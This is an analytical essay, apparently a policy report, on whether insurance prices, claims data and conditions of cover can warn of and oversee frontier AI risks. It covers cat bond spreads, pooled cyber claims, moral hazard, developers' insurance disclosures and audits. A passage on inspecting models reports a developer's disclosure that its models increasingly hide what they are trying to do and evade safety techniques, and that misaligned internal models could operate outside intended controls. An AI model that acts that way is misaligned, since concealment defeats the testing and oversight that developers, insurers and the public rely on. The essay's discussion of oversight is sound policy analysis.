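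Mythos would have been a good test if more cyber bonds had been issued. Almost none were issued in the months around the announcement, so there were no regular prices to compare before and after it. Investors could still trade older cyber bonds, but the widely published yields cover catastrophe bonds of every kind, so they can't be used to track cyber bond prices between April and July.

The coupon yield for the whole catastrophe bond market rose slightly to 9.46% in June, according to *Cat bond market coupon yield rises slightly to 9.46%, but softening continues* (Evans, 2026). *Catastrophe bond seasonal spread tightening gains momentum in July* (Evans, 2026) reports that the usual seasonal fall in spreads sped up in July. These movements are weak evidence about hacking risk, because most catastrophe bonds cover natural disasters and spreads tend to fall as the hurricane season passes.

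By September the two parts of the yield were moving in opposite directions. Spreads fell 9.5% that month while yields on government debt rose (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall 9.5% in September*). A month later, spreads were at their lowest since 2017 (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*). Using the overall figure as a guide to AI risk would imply that autumn 2026 was unusually safe, even though critical software flaws were causing alarm at the time.

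The overall figure could easily hide a cyber signal. If cyber bonds are 2% of the market and their spread jumps from 8 percentage points to 12, the market average rises by only 0.08 points. If the average spread is 5 points, a seasonal fall of 9.5% lowers it by almost 0.5 points, about six times as much.

Separate cyber figures would solve that problem, but others would remain. Most cyber bonds pay only for a single enormous event, so their spreads could stay flat even if the number of smaller attacks doubled.

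### Exclusions and withdrawn cover

An insurer worried about a risk may stop covering it before changing any prices. Insurers' first response to Mythos came within weeks and concerned policy wordings more than premiums. Unlike a premium, an exclusion also specifies the cause of loss that worries the insurer.

The wording can still mislead an observer about timing. The Insurance Services Office introduced its AI exclusions three months before the Mythos announcement, but the forms have little to do with hacking, so the timing is poor evidence of an early warning. The forms are also optional, so their publication doesn't show how many insurers were worried enough to use them. Once an exclusion is in place, it may stay for years and can't signal the next change in risk.

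Withdrawn cover is just as hard to interpret. In the 1970s private insurers refused to sell more than $95 million of liability cover for a nuclear plant. Wood considers what this implied about larger accidents. The refusal could be treated as an infinite price, which would suggest that insurers were certain of disaster, but they may equally have thought such accidents very unlikely and been unable to spread the risk. Cyber insurance depends on a few large reinsurers. If one of them cut back because of hurricane losses, many insurers might reduce their cyber cover at once, and an observer could mistake this for widespread alarm about AI.

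### What claims can reveal

Claims arrive after somebody has suffered a loss, so in one sense they fail the first test. But early claims could warn of many more to come, especially if criminals adopt a new tool gradually. Insurers also hear about attacks that never become public, because a company has to report a breach to its insurer if it wants the insurer to pay. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey of security leaders in the United States, Britain and Ireland in which 71% said they might not report a data breach.

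Pooling claims data across insurers would make it much more useful. An insurer that normally receives 500 claims a year expects about 42 a month. If the rate rose by a fifth, to 50 a month, the insurer would probably not notice at first, because chance alone often moves the monthly count by six or seven. Ten such insurers reporting to one authority would normally have about 417 claims a month between them, with a typical variation of about 20. The same rise, to 500, would stand out in the first month, provided companies reported promptly.

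American insurers already report cyber claims to state regulators, but annual totals arrive too late to give early warning. Insurers should report a monthly count that also includes claims later closed without payment, because an attack that causes losses below the deductible is still evidence of what attackers can do. Nuclear regulators use near misses in much the same way, and rely more on the trend in near misses than on the number.

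Even pooled claims would leave out most cyber losses, which are uninsured. Insured companies may also have better security than others because insurers require it, so attackers could be having much more success against uninsured companies. Pain and Romanosky also say that insurers can see little of what happens inside their customers' systems, and that some customers avoid sharing information because they fear it will affect their premiums or cover.

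### Which disclosures would help

Public authorities can test what a model can do, but they usually don't know what an attack costs a dentist's office or how many factories depend on the same software. Insurers have records of the costs, and their modellers map the shared suppliers. Pain and Romanosky report that intrusions through outside technology companies caused 23.3% of cyber incidents in 2024, up from 10.9% in 2020. A change like that could allow one powerful exploit to cause thousands of claims, but it would not be visible in an average premium.

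To use insurers' records as a warning, an authority would need a few details with each month's claims:

| Disclosure | What an authority could learn |
|---|---|
| Number of policies in force | Whether claims are rising faster than the number of customers |
| Dates of intrusion, discovery and claim | How much of a recent fall is only late reporting |
| How the attacker got in, and when a fix for the flaw became public | Whether attackers are exploiting flaws faster |
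| Suppliers and AI models involved | Whether one failure is reaching many companies |
| Technical price and market price | Whether insurers' estimates of risk have changed or only competition has |

The date of the fix may be the most useful detail. Investigators often can't prove that an attacker used AI. But if the usual gap between a published fix and an attack fell from three weeks to three days, an authority would know that customers had less time to install updates, whether or not AI was writing the exploits.

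If insurers reported the technical price, which actuaries calculate before adjusting for competition, it would remove much of the ambiguity in premiums. In the hypothetical case of the $4,000 policy, competition lowered the premium even though expected losses had risen. A customer would have seen only a discount, but a regulator with both prices would have known that insurers thought the risk had grown. Insurers would also have to report their ambiguity loading separately, so that regulators didn't mistake greater uncertainty for a higher estimate of claims.

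Insurers are unlikely to volunteer all this information. Claims records are valuable to competitors, and a public map of the suppliers that thousands of companies share would help attackers choose targets. A regulator could require confidential reports and publish only totals. It would also have to keep the information from being used against the customers who supplied it. Otherwise, those customers might tell their insurers even less.

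Claims data can't reveal a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Authorities have to test the models to find one. Claims are more useful after a test has found something. For example, after the Mythos announcement, an authority with monthly reports could have checked whether attackers were exploiting new flaws faster, and warned companies while the best downloadable models were still months behind Mythos.

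## Whether conditions of cover can oversee AI developers

An insurer that has to pay for its customers' accidents has reason to inspect them, set conditions, charge riskier customers more and refuse the riskiest. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance. It doesn't depend on an accurate price, because an insurer with no idea how likely a capability jump is could still refuse to cover a developer that protects its models poorly against theft.

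### Moral hazard and Trout's test

Insurance can also make customers less careful, because someone else will pay. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $6 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the developer's own saving depends on how much of the disaster it would pay for:

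| Developer's position | Its own loss in a disaster | Yearly saving from the measure | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, can pay the full $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, has only $300 million | $300 million | $3 million | No |
| Insured above $50 million, and the insurer ignores the measure | $50 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Insured above $50 million, and the insurer cuts the premium by $9.5 million | $50 million | $10 million | Yes |

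Lawyers call the developer in the second row judgment-proof, because it can't lose more than it has. The third row shows moral hazard, because the insurer's cover removes the developer's incentive to use the measure. In the fourth row, the insurer restores that incentive, but only because it knows that the developer uses the measure and that the measure works.

Under Trout's test, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. The right comparison is with an uninsured developer. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster is 2% without insurance and 3% with insurance but no inspections. If inspections lower the chance to 2.5%, it is still higher than it would be without insurance.

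Trout cites mixed evidence on whether insurance reduces harm. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers. Jin and Vasserman (2021) found that drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer, although they were safer than average to begin with. Insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to increase harm, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce it. Trout attributes this difference to insurers working harder when one accident could cost them a great deal. That is encouraging for frontier AI, but engineers understand how storage tanks leak better than they understand how frontier AI could fail.

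### Nuclear inspections and cyber security conditions

Nuclear power is Trout's best example. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and adjusts each premium by an "Engineering Rating Factor" based on what the inspectors find. Trout reports that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%, and gives insurers much of the credit. They probably deserve some, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also supervised these plants, so the record can't show how much.

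The price adjustment probably gave the insurers less influence than the law did. A 40% surcharge on the average 1987 liability premium of about $800,000 per reactor would have cost $320,000 a year, which is little to a company that runs a nuclear plant. The law requires operators to have liability cover, and American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on some of it, so an operator that dislikes an inspector's demands can't switch to a more lenient rival.

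Cyber insurers have no monopoly, yet after the ransomware surge many of them made multi-factor authentication a condition of cover. According to Trout, they have since reached a consensus on requiring both it and endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack). Insurers can therefore spread a security practice through thousands of companies. It is harder to say how much harm this prevented, because insurers also raised their prices sharply at the time, which would have lowered loss ratios anyway.

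The insurers made those demands in a hard market, when customers had few alternatives. Trout observes that in a soft market, pressure to cut prices may weaken insurers' efforts to prevent losses. The cyber insurance market was still soft in 2026, so a customer who objected to a new condition had a better chance of finding an insurer that would waive it.

### What the sceptics learned from cyber insurance

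Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) examined the record of cyber insurers in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They conclude, in a passage that Trout quotes, that liability insurers probably won't set prices that give AI companies a reason to become safer.

To find out whether a security control works, an insurer has to know which customers used it and how attackers got past it. Cyber insurers had trouble learning either. They relied on long annual questionnaires in which customers described their own security. After an attack, insurers sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because those findings could become evidence of negligence. This made the customer harder to sue but less likely to learn from the attack. Criminals also kept changing their methods. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against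 AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) adds that assessing a company's cyber risk can require deep technical expertise and intrusive access to its systems.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have begun to solve the first problem by scanning customers' systems continuously, often with help from cloud companies. Trout largely agrees with the critics about the lawyers and sees no real remedy except changes in the law, such as rules that force companies to disclose breaches. CSIS is less impressed, arguing that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still never developed the verification that would let underwriters "discipline risk rather than merely price it".

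Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that even insurers who know exactly what works will spend less on prevention if they expect to lose customers to rivals before recovering the money. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example of a $4,000 policy spends $1,500 on improving a customer's security, which halves the expected loss to $1,000 a year. The insurer needs 18 months to recover its money, but after 12 months a rival that spent nothing can offer the now safer customer a lower price.

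The objection is weaker against an insurer that covers a whole industry, and Trout notes that even the sceptics think specialised insurers can be quite effective. Trout also notes that both sides have argued mainly from examples. Even accurate lists of successes and failures don't show how often either happens.

Insurers of frontier AI developers would also have too few claims to learn which safeguards work, a problem cyber insurers didn't have. Suppose 5,000 cyber customers use a security control and make 50 claims in a year, while 5,000 others don't use it and make 150. The insurer has good reason to require the control, even if some of the gap exists because careful companies are more likely to adopt it. But if an insurer covered five frontier developers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, it should expect only one catastrophe in 20 years. It would have to choose its conditions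 using tests, near misses and engineering judgement instead.

### Would developers be liable?

A liability insurer has a direct financial reason to prevent harm only if its customer would have to pay for it. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) reports that many legal scholars think victims will usually be unable to prove negligence or a defective product, because nobody can see how an AI system reached its decision. These scholars therefore favour strict liability for companies that distribute AI commercially. Strict liability would increase insurers' potential losses and reduce how much they could save through skilled legal defence.

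Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, objects that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. If the AI company's liability insurer must cover the same injuries, the public pays for cover twice, the second time through higher prices. For example, if strict liability prevented $20 million of injuries a year but added $30 million to the cost of insurance, the public would be $10 million worse off.

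This argument is good for common injuries, which many people have cover for, but weaker for the harms that a jump in hacking ability might cause. If insurance pays only about 1% of the world's losses from cyber incidents, as the estimate cited by Currat and colleagues suggests, there is very little cover to duplicate. A rule limited to catastrophes, like the one Trout favours, would avoid much of the problem Geistfeld raises.

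### What developers have disclosed about their insurance

Frontier developers do buy outside cover. The three relevant kinds Trout describes are technology errors and omissions, general liability, and cyber, and business customers practically insist on the last two. But Trout considers it all but guaranteed that these policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If they do, the insurers have no money at stake in preventing those disasters.

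The amounts are also small for companies of this size. Semafor reported that OpenAI had obtained cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, possibly up to $300 million, though accounts of the figure differed. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims (self-insurance) and creating a captive insurer.

Anthropic warned in its S-1 in October 2026 that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (reported in Zeballos-Roig (2026), *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). An S-1 is the document that a company files with American regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic added that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1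 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in an S-1, so the warning is not an estimate of what insurers could pay.

Other disclosures are more concrete. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that the cost of insuring its directors and officers is rising. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. An insurer can cap how much of those losses it covers, which leaves the developer liable for everything above the cap.

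### Self-insurance and harms larger than the company

A developer that insures itself still has a financial reason to be careful (see the first row of the earlier table), but no outsider checks its work. The lack of outside checks matters less if the developer can pay for the harm it causes. Trout estimated that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total, and thought in 2025 that a sudden liability of that size could well bankrupt an AI start-up, though possibly not Anthropic.

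Anthropic's finances have since changed substantially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that the company has $131 billion on hand, more than six times Trout's benchmark. Not all of that money would be available to victims, because Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, but it could probably still pay for a $20 billion disaster without insurance.

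A sum of $131 billion could not pay for the worst harms. Trout cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a developer's model helped someone cause a pandemic on that scale, $131 billion would cover less than 1% of the harm, and adding a $20 billion insurance programme would hardly change the proportion.

Trout concludes that developers' inability to pay for all the harm they might cause is not the main reason to involve insurers. Developers may neglect rare disasters even when they could pay for them, because they are racing for market share and because rivals would benefit from their safety research. There may also be a winner's curse, in which the fastest developer is the one that most underestimates the danger. An outside insurer is not competing with developers for market share.

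However, insurers can also suffer from a winner's curse. If several compete to cover a developer, the one that most underestimates the risk will probably offer the lowest price and the mildest conditions. Trout thinks insurers' dislike of ambiguity protects them from this. It may, but the 2026 cyber market shows that competition can weaken that caution. A single specialised insurer would not have to compete for customers.

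### Inspecting a model

Trout argues that AI is easier to inspect than nuclear power was, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system but not a reactor. This is true of models that customers already use, but it helps less with the unreleased or restricted models that worry Gallagher Re, because an insurer would have to negotiate access to those.

Access might not be enough. According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed that its models are now better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding what they are trying to do, and that its ability to measure how well their aims match its own "may decline as a result". It also relies increasingly on its models for research, including safety research. Nuclear inspectors never had to deal with deliberate concealment by the reactor itself. If the developer can't be sure how to interpret its own tests, an insurer's visiting engineers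 are unlikely to do better.

An insurer could still inspect many things that don't depend on the model's honesty. It could check who can copy the model's weights, whether staff can shut a system down quickly, and whether the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally. Cyber and nuclear insurers already make similar checks. Such checks would reduce some of the danger from a jump in capability without requiring anyone to predict the jump.

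### Acting before release

Insurers have little power to delay a release by charging more. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour. Suppose a developer of that size buys $300 million of errors and omissions cover for $9 million a year, which is 3% of the limit and the top of the usual range Trout gives. A 40% surcharge of the kind nuclear insurers can impose would cost $3.6 million, about half an hour's revenue. Even on a $2 billion catastrophe policy priced at 10% of the limit, the same surcharge would cost $80 million, about ten and a half hours' revenue.

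Refusing cover is a bigger threat, but only if the developer needs the policy to do business. Customers who insist that developers carry general liability and cyber cover give insurers some influence over ordinary safety practices. Catastrophe cover gives insurers no influence at present, because nobody requires developers to have it. This is the strongest reason for Trout's proposed mandate, however well or badly insurers would price the cover.

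With a mandate in place, an insurer could insist that cover for a new model begins only after the insurer's testers have examined it. Until then, the developer would have to delay the release or carry the risk itself. This condition would also ease the central difficulty in pricing a jump, because a policy sold in January would no longer automatically cover a model released in June, and the insurer could price each model once it existed. It would not help cyber insurers, whose customers can be attacked with any model that criminals can get.

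A condition that applies only at release could also come too late. Anthropic's filing includes the risk that misaligned models used internally could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems or operate outside its intended controls. Such harm can happen before release, so an insurer would need conditions on training and internal use as well.

So far, developers have decided for themselves whether to slow down. Anthropic says in its filing that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if its evaluations show a need for more testing, and that this could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, as reported by Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again).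 Should we be worried?* A developer that expects to lose customers by being careful has reason to want a rule that binds its rivals too, but an insurer could impose such a rule only if it covered all of them.

### Audits and government testing

Governments have other ways to examine developers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models directly, as it did with Mythos. Illinois will require annual independent audits starting in 2028 under SB 315. California already requires major developers to report their safeguards to the government and protects employees who raise concerns.

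| Overseer | Main source of leverage | What it loses if it misses a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Price, conditions and refusal of cover | Its own money, up to the policy limit |
| Government evaluator | Technical findings that officials and the public can act on | Credibility |
| Independent auditor | A legal duty on the developer to undergo the audit | Reputation and future fees |

An insurer has the clearest financial reason to look hard for problems but no legal right to inspect the developer. Under an audit law, the developer can't avoid scrutiny by buying less insurance. Insurance and mandatory audits could therefore work well together, with auditors supplying facts and underwriters deciding how much those facts should change the premium.

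Insurers would find it useful if an auditor confirmed that a developer's safeguards exist, that staff follow the company's own safety rules, and that incident records are complete. Insurers mentioned premiums of 6% to 10% of the policy limit to Trout. If those rates also applied to a $2 billion policy, a developer that moved from the top of the range to the bottom after a convincing audit would save $80 million a year, enough to pay for a very thorough audit.

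Audits would supply only part of the information underwriters lack. An auditor can confirm that safeguards are in place, but the insurer would still have to estimate how often they will be attacked, how often they will fail, how many customers one failure would reach, and what courts would decide. Yearly audits, like the yearly questionnaires that cyber insurers used, can also go out of date between reviews. At the pace of progress in AI hacking that the AI Security Institute has measured, a report from January could be badly out of date by autumn, so an insurer would want a shorter check before each major release.

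Lawyers could also weaken audits, since a developer has a reason to keep the auditor's questions narrow if a written finding might later help to prove negligence. The law can counter this by specifying what auditors must examine and who may read the full report. EconoFact expects that better disclosure rules would widen the range of AI risks that insurers can price and manage. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system. Insurers would learn from it how safeguards fail in practice, which an audit of one company may not reveal.

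### Could private oversight displace public oversight?

If insurers seemed to have the problem under control, governments might not build their own expertise. Trout takes this concern seriously but points to cases where private and public oversight supported each other. For example, American car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags, and nuclear insurers inspect plants that government regulators also supervise.

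Insurers might instead lobby to protect their customers from liability. Trout cites Deng and Zanjani (2016), who found surprisingly little evidence that the insurance lobby had much influence on the major American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. This is somewhat reassuring, but an insurer whose only customers are a few AI developers would share their interests more closely than a general insurer does.

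In the article on AI governance, Trout goes further and argues that the challenge of regulating frontier AI "can be largely outsourced to the market". This argument does not account for policy limits, which give an insurer little reason to make the worst disasters smaller, even though it has good reason to make disasters less likely. An insurer with a $2 billion limit loses the same amount in a $3 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one. A measure that would shrink the larger disaster to $50 billion would save the public $50 billion but would not reduce the insurer's loss.

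Governments therefore need their own testers, particularly for harms above the limit and harms no court would make a developer pay for. They would need the same expertise to judge an insurer's inspections.
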